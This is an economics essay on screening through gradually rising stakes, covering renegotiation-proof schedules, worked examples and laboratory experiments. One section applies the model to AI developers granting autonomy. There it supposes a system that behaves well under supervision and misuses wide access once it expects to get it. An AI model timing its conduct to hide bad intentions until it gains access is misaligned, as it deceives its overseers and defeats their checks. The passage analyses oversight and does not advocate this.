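# Whether a principal can commit to a slow schedule of rising stakes

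## Background: why stakes are raised in steps and why the plan is hard to keep

People often start small with someone whose intentions they do not know. *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships, Venture Capital Markets, and Lending* (Hua, 2024) opens with a manager who cannot tell whether a new employee will work honestly or shirk as soon as it benefits him. She starts him on minor projects, where failure does the firm little harm, and moves him to bigger ones as long as he does well. She hopes that an employee who will eventually let the firm down will do so early, while little depends on him.

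But if the employee expects an important project next month, he will behave this month and do his damage then. The minor projects expose him only if he believes the major ones are a long way off. Suppose the manager does mean to go slowly, he believes her, and he does good work for the first few months. Most of the people she was worried about would have misbehaved by this point, so he is probably fine, and keeping him on minor projects wastes his time and the firm's money. She would now like to abandon the slow plan and promote him, and he would like that too. But an employee who sees this coming has no reason to misbehave early, so she learns very little from his months of good work.

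In economics, the *principal* decides how much to entrust to the *agent*. The *stakes* are the amount she entrusts at a given time, and the *schedule* is her plan for how the stakes will change as long as the agent doesn't betray her. *Screening* means setting the stakes so that untrustworthy agents reveal themselves.

Stakes also rise in steps outside the workplace. In a summary of his research, Joel Watson, the economist behind much of the theory, pointed to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. Countries rarely sign one huge agreement, because a country that honoured it while the other cheated would face disaster. Instead, they agree on a few issues and add more later.

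People also start small when bad intentions are not a concern. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies business partners who are equally uncertain about how well they will work together. A small first order is then a cheap test. An incompetent supplier does not hide his incompetence until a large order arrives, so the buyer can order more as soon as the evidence satisfies her, and she need not convince anyone that she will go slowly. Convincing the agent that the stakes will rise slowly becomes a problem only when he knows something about his own motives that the principal does not, and can time his behaviour accordingly.

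### The trust game

Hua sets out a simple game that captures the problem. Think of each round as a month.

- The principal picks the stakes, written α (alpha), anywhere from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- The agent sees α and either cooperates or betrays.
- If he cooperates, each side earns α that month and they go on to the next.
- If he betrays, the game ends. He collects x times α, and the principal loses c times α.

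The principal knows c, the damage a betrayal does at full stakes, but she knows only the probability distribution of x, the agent's gain from such a betrayal.

Both sides care less about later payoffs than about present ones, and the discount rate r measures how much less. A payoff t months away is worth e^(−rt) times the same payoff today. With r = 0.1, a payoff next month is worth about 90% of the same payoff today, and an income of 1 a month forever is worth 1/r, or 10, today.

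This gives a clean line between two kinds of agent. Hold the stakes constant at some level α. An agent who cooperates for ever gets α/r, and one who betrays at once gets αx. The α cancels, so the agent prefers to cooperate for ever if x is at most 1/r, and prefers to betray if x is higher. An agent on the first side of the line is a *good type* and an agent on the second is a *bad type*. (The line at exactly 1/r assumes very short rounds. With rounds of a full month and r = 0.1 it sits at about 10.5, and it moves down towards 10 as the rounds shrink.)

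A good type may still gain something from betrayal, and he would betray if he thought the stakes were about to drop to zero permanently. He counts as good because a steady future is worth more to him than a single betrayal. A bad type need not be malicious, and he may cooperate for a long time if he expects the stakes to keep rising. But the stakes cannot rise above 1, so at some point he has nothing more to gain by waiting, and he betrays. Hua notes that a higher x works much like greater impatience.

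The principal's problem is hard only because she cannot see x. If she could, she would give a good type full stakes from the first day and a bad type none at all. Suppose r = 0.1, c = 20, and half of all applicants are bad types with x = 15. With full stakes from the start, the principal gains about 10 from a good employee and loses 20 from a bad one, so on average she loses. With constant stakes of one tenth, she gains 1 or loses 2, so she still loses on average. In general, if q is the share of good types, constant stakes of any size give her an expected gain only if q/r is greater than (1 − q)c. Keeping stakes low throughout therefore doesn't help, but stakes that are low when bad types betray and high afterwards could.

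If the principal sets the stakes at one tenth for one month and then raises them to full, a bad employee will wait for full stakes before betraying her. Betraying in the trial month gives him 1.5. Behaving for that month and then betraying at full stakes gives him 0.1 now and 15 a month later, worth about 13.7 in total after discounting, and she loses 20. If bad employees betrayed during the trial month instead, she would lose only 2 half of the time and gain more than 9 the other half. To bring the betrayal forward, she has to raise the stakes slowly enough that he gains nothing by waiting, and one can calculate that pace.

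In the game, gains and losses all grow in exact proportion to the stakes, the principal notices a betrayal at once, and the agent has nobody else to work for. These are strong assumptions, and real cases break each of them, some badly.

### Promises, and what happens to them

*Commitment* is the ability to keep to a plan even when one would later prefer to change it. A principal with full commitment announces her schedule at the start and cannot change it afterwards, so the agent believes her. She can raise the stakes as slowly as screening requires.

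Most principals cannot commit to a schedule, so we look for schedules that both sides would follow of their own accord. Game theorists do this using an *equilibrium*, which is a pair of plans, one for each side, in which neither side would gain by departing from its own plan while the other keeps to theirs. An equilibrium here also requires the principal to update her opinion of the agent sensibly as she watches him.

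This rules out surprisingly few of the schedules that the principal would want to abandon. Suppose both sides expect that if the manager ever departs from the schedule, say by handing over a big project early, every employee, good or bad, will betray her at once. They also expect that if an employee doesn't betray her, she will take him for a bad type and never trust him again. Given those expectations, she keeps to the schedule because she fears betrayal. The expectations are consistent with each other, and Hua shows that they deter the principal from changing any schedule that leaves her, at every stage, at least as well off as walking away.

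This is hard to believe as a description of how people behave. It requires a good employee who is promoted early to rob the firm because everyone expected him to. In practice, the principal would tell him that he has proved himself and that they should move on to serious work, and he would agree.

This is called *renegotiation*, in which the two sides carry out part of a plan and then replace the rest. A written contract does not obviously prevent it, since the manager and the employee would both gladly waive a clause against early promotion. In Hua's model, only the principal can propose a change. She may do so at the start of any round, and the players adopt the new path as long as it is consistent with what each type of agent would then want to do.

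She is most tempted to change the schedule in two ways. In a *jump*, she skips ahead to higher stakes because the agent has passed the dangerous part of the schedule. In a *stall*, she holds the stakes where they are because the dangerous part lies just ahead. If the remaining bad types are all due to betray in month thirty, she will by then much prefer to repeat month twenty-nine, in which everybody cooperates. A schedule is *renegotiation-proof* if she never gains by changing it, so she will keep to it even without a promise.

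Any slow schedule therefore raises two separate questions. Does it screen if everyone believes it? And will the principal keep to it once it has started to work? People who recommend starting small usually have an answer to the first question, but even a good answer does not settle the second, which is the subject of what follows.

In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), pairs of strangers played two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. The total at stake was always the same, and the players proposed how to split it between the rounds. Joint earnings were highest with about 60% of the stakes in the second round, and players moved towards that split as they repeated the game with new partners. This is decent evidence that starting small helps and that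 people can discover this for themselves. But the computer picked one player's proposal before the first round and applied it to both rounds, so nobody could raise the second-round stakes after seeing a partner cooperate. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would keep to a schedule they were free to change.

### Where the question comes from

Andreoni and colleagues trace the idea of proceeding in small steps to the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested in 1960 that groups fund public goods bit by bit. The version with hidden motives begins with Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which considers someone who must decide whether to trust another person and can learn about that person's motives only from their actions. The other person then gains by building a reputation for reliability, and may at some point gain by exploiting it. Sobel offered this as a reason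 why long arrangements can work without binding contracts.

In most of Sobel's analysis, the amount at stake each time is random. He also described a loan model in which a lender chooses the size of each loan, and a borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans in that model grow gradually. The trust game above has the same form, but its good types have different payoffs and its relationship has no fixed end.

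Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, made renegotiation a central question. He modelled two partners who are unsure of each other and set the stakes jointly, and asked which path of rising stakes would survive if they could renegotiate along the way. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he worked out the best arrangements for the same kind of partnership without requiring them to survive renegotiation. The paths differ, so the ability to commit changes how a relationship should grow as well as how safe the partners feel.

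Watson's models assumed that the partners had already agreed on a path for the stakes, and examined how they would behave along it. In a joint 2022 article, which is also the first chapter of Hua's dissertation, Hua and Watson made the choice of stakes part of the game. Their principal picks the stakes each month, so she can actually change the plan. They also allow for many degrees of badness where Watson had one, which matters because a schedule slow enough to expose one bad type may not expose another that is still waiting.

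### AI systems as agents

A company that develops AI systems has to decide how much a system may do without a person approving each step, and what it may access. This is the system's *autonomy*, which corresponds to the stakes. Autonomy is low when the system suggests changes to a program and an engineer reads every line, and high when it works for days on its own with passwords to live servers. The developer is the principal, the system is the agent, and betrayal means using the access for something the developer would have forbidden.

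An AI developer faces the same problem as the manager. If a system would misuse wide access and can predict when it will get it, its good behaviour under close supervision is weak evidence of what it will do later. Each month without an incident also makes the supervision look more like wasted money, so the developer is tempted to skip ahead to wide access. Several developers have published policies that tie more capable systems to stronger safeguards, so whether they will keep to their plans is a practical question.

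Other parts of the comparison are looser. The number x would have to stand for what a system gains, by its own objectives, from abusing its access, and r for how heavily it discounts the future. Nobody knows how to measure either number in a real system, or whether a given system's aims are stable enough for them to be meaningful. Unlike a manager, a developer can also retrain its agent. It also periodically replaces the agent with a new model, so a long record of good conduct may belong to a predecessor.

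Formal work on trust in AI agents has mostly addressed a related problem. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides, over two periods, whether to delegate a task to an AI agent or do it herself. The agent reports its confidence, may bluff on a hard task, and weighs the fee it can earn now against the reputation it needs to stay employed. This is close to Sobel's question about when to exploit the trust one has built. But the user can only delegate or refuse, so she has no schedule of rising stakes to keep or break.

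## Work out the slow schedule and test whether it survives success

How slowly the manager must raise the stakes follows from the bad employee's own arithmetic. Suppose the stakes are α today and grow by a fraction g each month. Betraying now brings him xα. If he puts it off for a month, he earns α for behaving in the meantime, and the prize he is waiting for grows by g × xα. But he also collects that prize a month later, which at a discount rate of r costs him r × xα. So he gains nothing by waiting if

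α + g × xα ≤ r × xα,

and dividing through by xα gives

g ≤ r − 1/x.

This is the speed limit. A bad type would rather betray today than next month if the stakes grow more slowly than this, but he waits if they grow faster. At the limit, he is indifferent. Hua derives the same expression for the growth of the stakes when rounds are very short. With month-long rounds, the stakes can rise each month by a factor of (x − 1)/(x × e^(−r)), which is nearly the same growth.

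The limit is higher for worse agents. With r = 0.1, it is 7.5% a month for an agent with x = 40, 5% for one with x = 20, and only 0.9% for one with x = 11. This is because a very greedy agent expects a large prize from betrayal, and he loses more by waiting another month than honest wages make up for. An agent only slightly worse than a good type loses very little by waiting, so he is the hardest to expose. At 0.9% a month, going from half stakes to full stakes takes more than six years. Hua proves that in any equilibrium where the principal trusts the agent at all, worse types never betray later than better ones.

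The limit is negative for a good type. An agent with x = 5 would betray only if the stakes shrank by more than 10% a month, so a schedule that never falls gives him no reason to betray.

### Plan A: the bad types betray at the start

A worked example shows where the problem starts. Its numbers don't come from any of the papers and are chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Let r = 0.1 a month, let every bad type have x = 20, let the principal lose c = 10 from a betrayal at full stakes, and let half of all agents be good. The speed limit is 0.1 − 1/20, or 5% a month. Full trust on the first day is worth 10 to the principal with a good agent and −10 with a bad one, so its average value is zero, as it is for any lower constant stakes.

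In plan A the stakes start at 0.5, rise by 5% a month, and stay at 1 once they get there. Reaching 1 takes ln 2/0.05, or 13.9 months. The bad types are indifferent about when to betray, so suppose they all betray at the start. A slightly slower rise would make them strictly prefer to do so. The plan's value to the principal is as follows.

- While the stakes are rising, a good agent brings her an income that grows by 5% a month and that she discounts by 10%. Its present value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)/0.05 = 5.
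- Full stakes for ever are worth 10 when they begin. They begin after 13.9 months, so today they are worth 10 × e^(−1.39) = 2.5. A good agent is therefore worth 7.5 altogether.
- A bad agent betrays at half stakes and costs her 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- Half of the agents are good, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 7.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.25.

The principal does best by starting the stakes at 0.5. If they start at s and rise at the speed limit, her payoff is 20s − 10s² with a good agent and −10s with a bad one. The average is 5s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5. A lower start reduces the loss from betrayal but takes too long to reach full stakes, while a higher start reaches full stakes sooner but loses too much if the agent is bad.

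So if everyone believes the plan, it turns a worthless relationship into one worth 1.25. Suppose the agent has not betrayed her by the end of the first day. Every bad type was due to betray by then, so she knows he is good. The rest of the plan is worth 7.5 to her, and the same to him because they earn equal amounts whenever he cooperates. Going to full stakes immediately would be worth 10 to each of them, so they both prefer to do that.

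A bad agent can work this out before he starts. Suppose he expects her to hold the stakes at half for a month and then raise them to full. If he betrays now, he gets 20 × 0.5 = 10. If he waits, he earns about 0.48 during the month and then gets 20 by betraying at full stakes, which is worth 18.1 today. The total is about 18.6, so he waits.

The plan's value to the principal then falls from 1.25 to about 0.48. She collects a month's income from everybody, but the month screens out nobody. The group is still half bad when she extends full trust to it, and extending full trust to such a group is worth nothing to her.

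A much smaller change has the same effect. Suppose she keeps to plan A for a year and jumps only then, when the stakes have already reached 0.91. The jump gains her less than 0.1. But a bad agent who foresees it can earn about 10.5 by behaving for a year and betraying at the jump, compared with 10 for betraying at the start, so he waits and she loses the screening. Lowering the earlier stakes to compensate does not help for long, because she gains by skipping any slow stretch that remains after the last bad type has gone, and the agent knows that.

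He doesn't even need to be confident about the jump, because the speed limit applies to the growth he expects. Suppose the stakes stay at one half, but he thinks they have some chance of doubling each month. A 5% chance is the same to him as steady growth of 5% a month, and any higher chance makes it worth his while to wait. Plan A already climbs at the limit, so any suspicion of a jump is enough to spoil it. A principal who climbs at 4% a month leaves room for a suspected chance of about 1% a month, and this only slightly reduces the plan's value to her, from 1.25 to about 1.08. But the slower climb doesn't protect her against an agent who puts himself in her position and sees that she will want to jump.

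### Plan B: the bad types wait until the top

Bad types who are indifferent about when to betray might also all wait until the stakes reach 1. Plan B has the same path as plan A and differs only in that these types all wait.

A good agent is still worth 7.5 to the principal. A bad one now behaves for 13.9 months, which gains her 5, and then betrays her at full stakes, which loses her 10 at the time, or 2.5 discounted to today. So even a bad agent is worth 2.5 to her, and the average across good and bad agents is 5, four times the value of plan A.

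Small stakes serve a different purpose here than in plan A, where they expose the bad agents at little loss to the principal. In plan B, the promise of growth keeps the bad agents honest for more than a year, which delays the damage until it matters less to her. Hua notes that the principal likes this pattern best when she loses less from a betrayal than even the mildest bad type gains, as she does here.

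But she learns nothing while the stakes rise. In month thirteen half the group is still bad, and all the bad members are about to betray her. When the stakes are at s and nobody has betrayed yet, the rest of plan B is worth 20s(1 − s) to her. That is 5 at the start, 1.6 after a year, and nothing at full stakes, where she would again be giving full trust to a half-bad group.

So she would rather stall. By repeating a month she earns about α, but she loses rV because the rest of the plan, worth V, is delayed by a month. She gains by stalling whenever V is less than α/r, the value of a permanently honest agent at the present stakes. In plan B, V and α/r both equal 5 on the first day. V then falls and α/r rises, so she wants to stall almost from the beginning, and more strongly every month.

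The agent can foresee this too. If he expects the stakes to stick at 0.9, he has nothing to wait for once they get there, because flat stakes are well below his speed limit, so he betrays. But then she prefers to stall just before 0.9, because that is now the dangerous moment. Repeating this reasoning moves the betrayals back down the path until they all happen at the start, which is plan A, where she wants to jump.

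If the bad types betray immediately, the principal will then jump to high stakes, so they should wait. But if they wait, she will stop raising the stakes, so they should betray immediately. If she is free to change the schedule, then, the betrayals can't all come at one moment. They have to be spread out, so that at each point she still has some reason for caution but also gains something by raising the stakes.

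A similar problem arises in pricing. A monopolist selling a durable good would like to charge eager customers a high price first and cut it later for everyone else, but the eager customers foresee the cut and wait. The Coase conjecture holds that if the seller can change her price often enough, she ends up charging a low price from the start. This doesn't imply that the principal in the trust game will give in and start at high stakes, though Hua points out that it seems to. The conclusion doesn't carry over partly because a betrayal harms the principal, whereas a sale at a low price still earns the seller something.

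### The test

The reasoning about the two plans works for any schedule. At each date on it, including the first:

1. Write down who is left, assuming that everybody has behaved so far as the schedule expects. This gives the share of good types, and which bad types are still waiting.
2. Work out what the rest of the schedule is worth to the principal if she keeps to it.
3. Work out what she would get by jumping ahead and by stalling. A jump may bring some betrayals forward, so count their cost at the new stakes.
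4. If either change is worth more than keeping to the schedule, ask whether the agent could have foreseen it. If he could, go back to the beginning and work out again when each bad type betrays, now that he expects the change.

This is what the second and third steps give for the two plans. Every value is what the principal expects from that date onwards.

| Plan and date | Stakes | Good types among those left | Keep | Jump to full stakes | Repeat last month |
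|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, just after the start | 0.50 | all | 7.50 | 10.00 | – |
| A, month 6 | 0.67 | all | 8.94 | 10.00 | 8.72 |
| A, month 12 | 0.91 | all | 9.92 | 10.00 | 9.82 |
| B, at the start | 0.50 | half | 5.00 | 0.00 | – |
| B, month 6 | 0.67 | half | 4.39 | 0.00 | 4.60 |
| B, month 12 | 0.91 | half | 1.62 | 0.00 | 2.31 |
| B, month 13.9 | 1.00 | half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Plan A fails because of the jump at every date until it reaches the top, and plan B fails because of the stall.

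People tend to skip the fourth step, which matters a great deal. Suppose the principal announces plan A, every agent believes her, and she jumps as soon as the first day is over. She has lost 5 on each bad agent and now gains 10 from each good one, so on average she makes 2.5, twice what plan A is worth if she keeps to it. A surprise jump is an excellent policy for someone who hires once. But if she hires again, and the next employee has heard how quickly the last one was promoted, he will wait for his own promotion. So a principal who concludes from a successful early jump that the slow schedule was unnecessary may be right about that agent and still have spoiled the method for the next one.

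Hua shows that if a schedule climbs exactly at the speed limit of the next type due to betray, we don't have to check every possible change at every date. If the principal never gains by skipping one round, repeating one round, or adjusting only the current stakes, she never gains by a longer jump either, such as skipping twenty months. Plan A fails even this smaller test on the first day, because skipping a single month raises the value of the rest from 7.50 to 7.75.

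Jumps and stalls also differ in who wants them. Hua observes that every type of agent would welcome any jump the principal wants, but that some stalls would suit the principal and no type of agent. A rule requiring both sides to agree to any change would therefore block those stalls but would not prevent jumps.

### The jump and the stall in published work

Hua draws both failures for a group with many degrees of badness. Rounds last a month and r is 0.1, as above. About 38% of agents are good, and the bad are spread evenly between x = 11.5 and x = 30.

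In the schedule that illustrates the jump, every bad type betrays in the first month, and the stakes then rise slowly to 1 in month thirty. The mildest bad types will betray at once only if the principal raises the stakes by no more than about 0.9% a month, so the stakes must start at about 0.77 to reach 1 by month thirty. From the second month onwards, she knows that the agent is good and would like to skip straight to month thirty.

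In the schedule that illustrates the stall, no bad type betrays until month thirty, when they all do. To keep even the greediest type waiting until then, the stakes must grow by about 6.8% a month, so they can start no higher than 0.15. When month thirty arrives, the principal would rather stall.

Hua includes one more schedule, which fails the test because it is too slow. In its early months every bad type strictly prefers to wait, so the principal could raise the stakes in some of those months without changing anybody's behaviour. She gives up income by keeping them low. The test detects this when it checks the current stakes by themselves.

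All three are equilibria in the ordinary sense, and they fail only once the principal can renegotiate.

Watson's two papers on partnerships show what partners lose when they can't commit. *Starting Small and Commitment* looks for the efficient arrangements, meaning those that nobody could improve for one type of partner without making another type worse off, given that each partner already knows his own type. The stakes in these arrangements generally start small and grow, and good and bad types separate quickly. This works however pessimistic the partners initially are about each other. The abstract contrasts this quick separation with the outcome in Watson's 1999 paper, where a strong renegotiation condition leaves exactly one path of rising stakes. So the main loss is quick separation. Partners who can't commit can still start small and end up cooperating, but they can't separate early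 and then keep to a slow climb that neither of them wants any more.

The 1999 paper also finds that the stakes rise and the types separate faster when both partners have private information than when only one does. The manager and her employee are the one-sided case, so results from the two-sided case will probably make her schedule look faster than it can be.

Watson ruled out stalls and jumps with separate conditions, each covering only small changes to the path. Hua and Watson later replaced them with a single condition that covers jumps of any length, and the test above is based on that condition.

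### A jump in the laboratory

All of this assumes that agents look ahead and calculate. There is some experimental evidence on what happens when stakes jump, but from a rather different game. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, most of them students in Beijing, into groups of four for twelve rounds. In each round everyone received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake.

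The researchers randomly assigned 18 groups to each of three paths. The first set played for 14 points in every round. The second played for 2 points in the first six rounds and then jumped to 14. The third started at 2 points, went up by 2 each round until it reached 12, and then played for 14. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six rounds, although two of the eighteen sessions used a top stake of 12 instead of 14.

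By the final round, 61.1% of the groups on the gradual path were still succeeding, compared with 33.3% of those that started low and jumped and 16.7% of those that started high. The jump caused the gap between the two low-start paths. Before it, around 70% of the groups on each were succeeding. When the stake went from 2 to 14, success in the groups that jumped fell to 33.3%. In the same round, the gradual groups went from 12 to 14, and their success held at 66.7%. Only about 15% of the people on the jumping path stopped paying in at that point, but a group of four failed if even one member did.

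These estimates are imprecise because each path had only 18 groups. Averaged over the last six rounds, the gap between the gradual path and the jump just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the gap between the gradual path and the high start is clear.

The groups probably broke down because the players doubted each other. The result doesn't show that jumps ruin screening, because this game has no bad types. A player who expects the other three to pay in earns most by paying in himself, so he has no reason to cooperate early and betray them later. The players also knew only the current stake, so they couldn't have been waiting for the jump. Ye and colleagues suppose that success at a low stake reassures people about slightly higher stakes but gives them little information about much higher ones. In a small follow-up, they asked 24 people what they expected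 the others to do, and the answers fitted this explanation.

The trust game leaves out this kind of doubt, since its good types are happy to accept a jump in the stakes. If real partners are more like the students, the principal can lose some good partners too by raising the stakes suddenly, which gives her a reason of her own to keep to the slow schedule. The students are limited evidence for this, because they couldn't talk to each other, whereas a manager and an employee can discuss a promotion before it happens.

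Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) ran an experiment closer to the manager's problem. They studied an open-ended partnership game and varied which levels of stakes the players could choose. As Hua summarises it, people who knew very little about each other's motives built trust when they could start small and raise the stakes gradually, which they chose to do.

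## Find a schedule that needs no promise

Plans A and B both fail because all the bad types betray at the same moment. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) spreads the betrayals out and finds a schedule that the principal can keep to without a promise.

Hua and Watson's bad types differ in x, so some can be due to betray later than others. Suppose it is month 5 and the principal wants to skip to month 9 of the schedule next month. She sets this month's stakes so that every type due to betray in months 5 to 8 betrays now, and every milder type prefers to stay. Next month, they resume the original schedule at month 9. To delay the schedule instead, she repeats the previous month and then continues. Hua and Watson call a schedule *alteration-proof*, their version of renegotiation-proof, if no such change is ever worth making.

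### Why the bad types leave one after another

Milder types have a lower speed limit, so the greediest leave first. As they leave, the stakes have to grow more slowly, because the next type to leave is always a little milder.

They have to leave gradually and steadily, because the principal would skip a period when few leave and stall before one when many do. We can work out the rate at which they leave by looking at the two smallest changes she could make to the schedule. Let V be what the rest of the schedule is worth to her at some date, and α the stakes at that date.

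- If she repeats a month, she earns about α from agents who have already shown that they will behave at those stakes. But the rest of the schedule comes a month later, which costs her rV. This doesn't pay if α is at most rV.
- If she skips a month, she gives up about α and gets the rest of the schedule a month sooner, which gains her rV. The agents who were due to betray in the skipped month still do so, at almost the same stakes. This doesn't pay if rV is at most α.

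Both conditions hold only if V = α/r. So at every date, the schedule is worth exactly as much to the principal as a permanently honest agent would be at the current stakes.

With rounds of a month, more than one schedule passes the test. Hua shows that they can't differ by much, because in all of them the principal's value lies between what an honest agent would be worth at last month's stakes and at this month's. As the rounds get shorter, these schedules converge on a single one. This is the main theorem, and its limit has two properties that we have now seen. While bad types remain, the stakes grow at

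r − 1/x,

where x belongs to the type about to betray, and the principal's value is always α/r. Good types never betray, and the stakes stay at 1 once the last bad type has gone.

### Where the stakes start

Let g be the monthly growth of the stakes and h the fraction of the remaining agents who betray each month. Growth adds gα/r to the principal's value each month. A betrayal costs her the future of the relationship, α/r, and the damage, cα. Her monthly income of α already makes up for the delay in everything else, so for her value to stay at α/r, the gains from growth and the losses from betrayal have to cancel:

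g × α/r = h × (α/r + cα), which gives h = g/(1 + rc).

Only bad types leave. So the share of good types among those who remain, which we can call p, also grows by h a month. The stakes grow 1 + rc times as fast as p does, and both reach 1 when the last bad type goes. That is only possible if

α = p^(rc + 1)

at every date. At the start p is simply q, the share of good types among all agents, so the stakes start at q^(rc + 1). Hua prints this starting level for one case, in which c = 1 and the bad types are evenly spread. Adding up the growth given by the theorem's equations produces it for any spread of types.

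The formula helps explain why the principal doesn't need to promise to follow the schedule. If she discarded the schedule in month ten and made a new one using everything she had learned, the new one would begin at the stakes she had already reached.

She also never has to refuse an agent outright. Suppose r = 0.1, c = 10 and bad types are near x = 20. If 90% of agents are good, she starts at 0.81 and reaches full stakes in about four months. If only 10% are good, she starts at 0.01 and takes more than seven and a half years. The relationship is still worth 0.1 to her in that second case, compared with 10 for full trust in an honest agent.

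### The running example again

In the example used for plans A and B, r = 0.1, c = 10, and half of the agents are good. Suppose the bad types now differ very slightly and are all close to x = 20. Then rc + 1 is 2, so the stakes start at 0.5² = 0.25. They grow by 5% a month and reach 1 after (ln 4)/0.05, or about 27.7 months. Each month 2.5% of the remaining agents betray. At the start, the principal expects a payoff of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

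This is how the schedule does in the test that plans A and B failed.

| Month | Stakes | Good types among those left | Keep | Jump to full stakes | Repeat last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.00 | – |
| 6 | 0.34 | 58% | 3.37 | 1.62 | 3.37 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 67% | 4.56 | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 78% | 6.15 | 5.68 | 6.13 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 91% | 8.30 | 8.22 | 8.28 |
| 27.7 | 1.00 | 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

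Keeping to the schedule is never worse for the principal than the alternatives, but the margins are small. Repeating a month barely lowers her expected payoff at any date, and by month 24 jumping to full stakes lowers it by less than 1%. A real manager with a small extra reason to hurry or wait, such as a deadline or a nervous boss, might well depart from the schedule.

In this example, full trust on the first day is worth 0 to the principal. If she could commit, plan A would be worth 1.25 and plan B, the best plan she could commit to, would be worth 5. Because she can't commit, she gets only half of that 5. The agents also do worse. A good agent expects about 4.4 instead of 7.5, and a bad one expects 5 instead of 10.

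She does better with no promise at all than with a binding promise to follow plan A, because plan A brings all the damage forward to the first day. In the new schedule she starts at half of plan A's starting stakes and spreads the damage over more than two years, which more than makes up for the slower climb. If she could have one promise enforced in this example, she should choose plan B's promise not to stall over plan A's promise not to jump.

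### How the mix of agents changes the climb

The starting level depends on how many agents are bad and how much damage they do. How greedy they are affects only how long the stakes take to rise.

Hua gives an example with r = 0.1 and c = 1, in which a third of the agents are good and the bad ones are spread evenly between x = 10.01 and x = 30. By the formulas, the stakes start at 0.30 and take about 83 months to reach 1. If the greediest agents have x = 60 instead, the stakes start at the same level but take only about 44 months to reach 1. This is because the same number of bad agents is spread over a wider range, so fewer of them are mild enough to take a long time to expose.

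The dissertation contradicts itself on how a worse worst type affects the schedule. In discussing the example, Hua writes that it makes the principal start lower and climb more slowly, as a smaller share of good types does. But in the proposition just before this passage, the climb gets shorter and the starting level stays the same. The proof and the formulas agree with the proposition, so the discussion is wrong. It is right about the share of good types. If only a fifth of agents are good, the stakes start at 0.17 and the climb takes about 149 months.

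So greedier agents don't make the principal worse off in this model. This result assumes that every bad type does the same damage, c, at given stakes. It no longer follows if the people who gain most from betrayal also do the most harm, as is usually the case with embezzlers.

The principal spends most of the schedule waiting for the mildest bad types, who are barely worse than good agents. In Hua's first example, the stakes reach 0.9 after about 33 months, and the last tenth takes another 50. Jumping to full stakes at that point would lower her value only from 9.00 to about 8.995, and I doubt many managers would wait four more years to avoid that loss.

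The theorem assumes a gap between the good types and the mildest bad type. Without that gap, some bad types lie arbitrarily close to the line at 1/r, and the stakes keep rising toward a ceiling without ever reaching it. Every bad type still betrays eventually, but the test no longer determines how high the ceiling is. Everyone prefers a ceiling of 1. Hua also points out that if the principal could switch permanently to full stakes, she would do so under any ceiling below 1 once few bad types were left.

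Hua suggests venture capital as an application. An investor who knows little about a founder, because the technology is complicated or the firm is far away, should invest less at first and take longer to take the company public. Hua says studies of staged financing by Gompers (1995) and Tian (2011) fit this. The support is weak, because an investor who doubted only whether the product would work would also pay in stages.

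### Who can change the plan

If the agent could veto skipping or repeating any part of the plan, plan A would still fail, but plan B would survive. Every type of agent would refuse the stall that the principal wants in plan B, because it delays the high stakes they are waiting for. She wouldn't want to skip ahead in plan B, since that only brings the betrayals closer. Because the veto would stop her from stalling, she could follow plan B and expect 5 instead of 2.5.

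Hua finds that if the agent alone could dictate changes, the stakes would start higher and rise at a rate that keeps the principal's value at zero, just enough to stop her from walking away, until all the bad types have gone. In the running example, full stakes on the first day already leave her with zero, so an agent with this power could set full stakes from the start.

The principal might also change the stakes without announcing it. The new schedule deters this without relying on the implausible threat that even good agents would then betray her. Hua constructs a version in which, if she raises the stakes early, the greedier of the remaining types betray her and the milder ones stay. Within two rounds the relationship returns to the schedule, at the point that matches what she has learned. An unannounced rise therefore has much the same effect as an announced jump, and she doesn't gain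 from it either.

An outcome in which the principal never trusts anybody also passes the test. If both sides expect no trust in future, even a good agent will take what he can from any positive stakes, so she offers none. But the principal and every type of agent are better off with the rising schedule, and Hua argues that they would agree to switch to it.

### Why she does not give in as a seller would

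The principal starts low and climbs slowly, while the monopolist in the Coase conjecture cuts her price at once, because the two earn different amounts while they wait. When the monopolist's price is too high for the remaining buyers, she sells nothing. If she still expects profits worth V, cutting the price a month sooner gains her rV without losing her any income, so she always wants to cut it sooner, and the buyers know this.

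The principal earns α every month from the agents who cooperate, and she gives that up if she skips ahead. She stops wanting to hurry once rV has fallen to α, however short the rounds are.

The harm done by a betrayal, which Hua also stresses, makes the principal start at lower stakes, but it doesn't cause her to raise them slowly. If a betrayal did no damage beyond ending the relationship, c would be zero and the formula would give a starting level of q. In the running example, she would start at 0.5 and still take about 14 months to reach full stakes. Stakes also differ from prices because raising them increases what both sides earn from cooperation, while a price divides a fixed gain between buyer and seller.

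### Do people go slowly when nothing makes them?

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) comes closest to testing this, because its players could change the stakes in every round. In the experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played as senders and receivers. In half of the sessions, the sender chose no, low, medium or high trust in each round, and the receiver then either returned the trust or defaulted. In the basic version, the sender got 24 for not trusting. Low trust brought her 32 if the receiver returned it and 20 if he defaulted, and high trust brought her 56 or nothing. After each round there was a 75% chance of another one. The receivers' payoffs shrank by a third every round, which made the receivers less patient than the senders. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and the players knew this.

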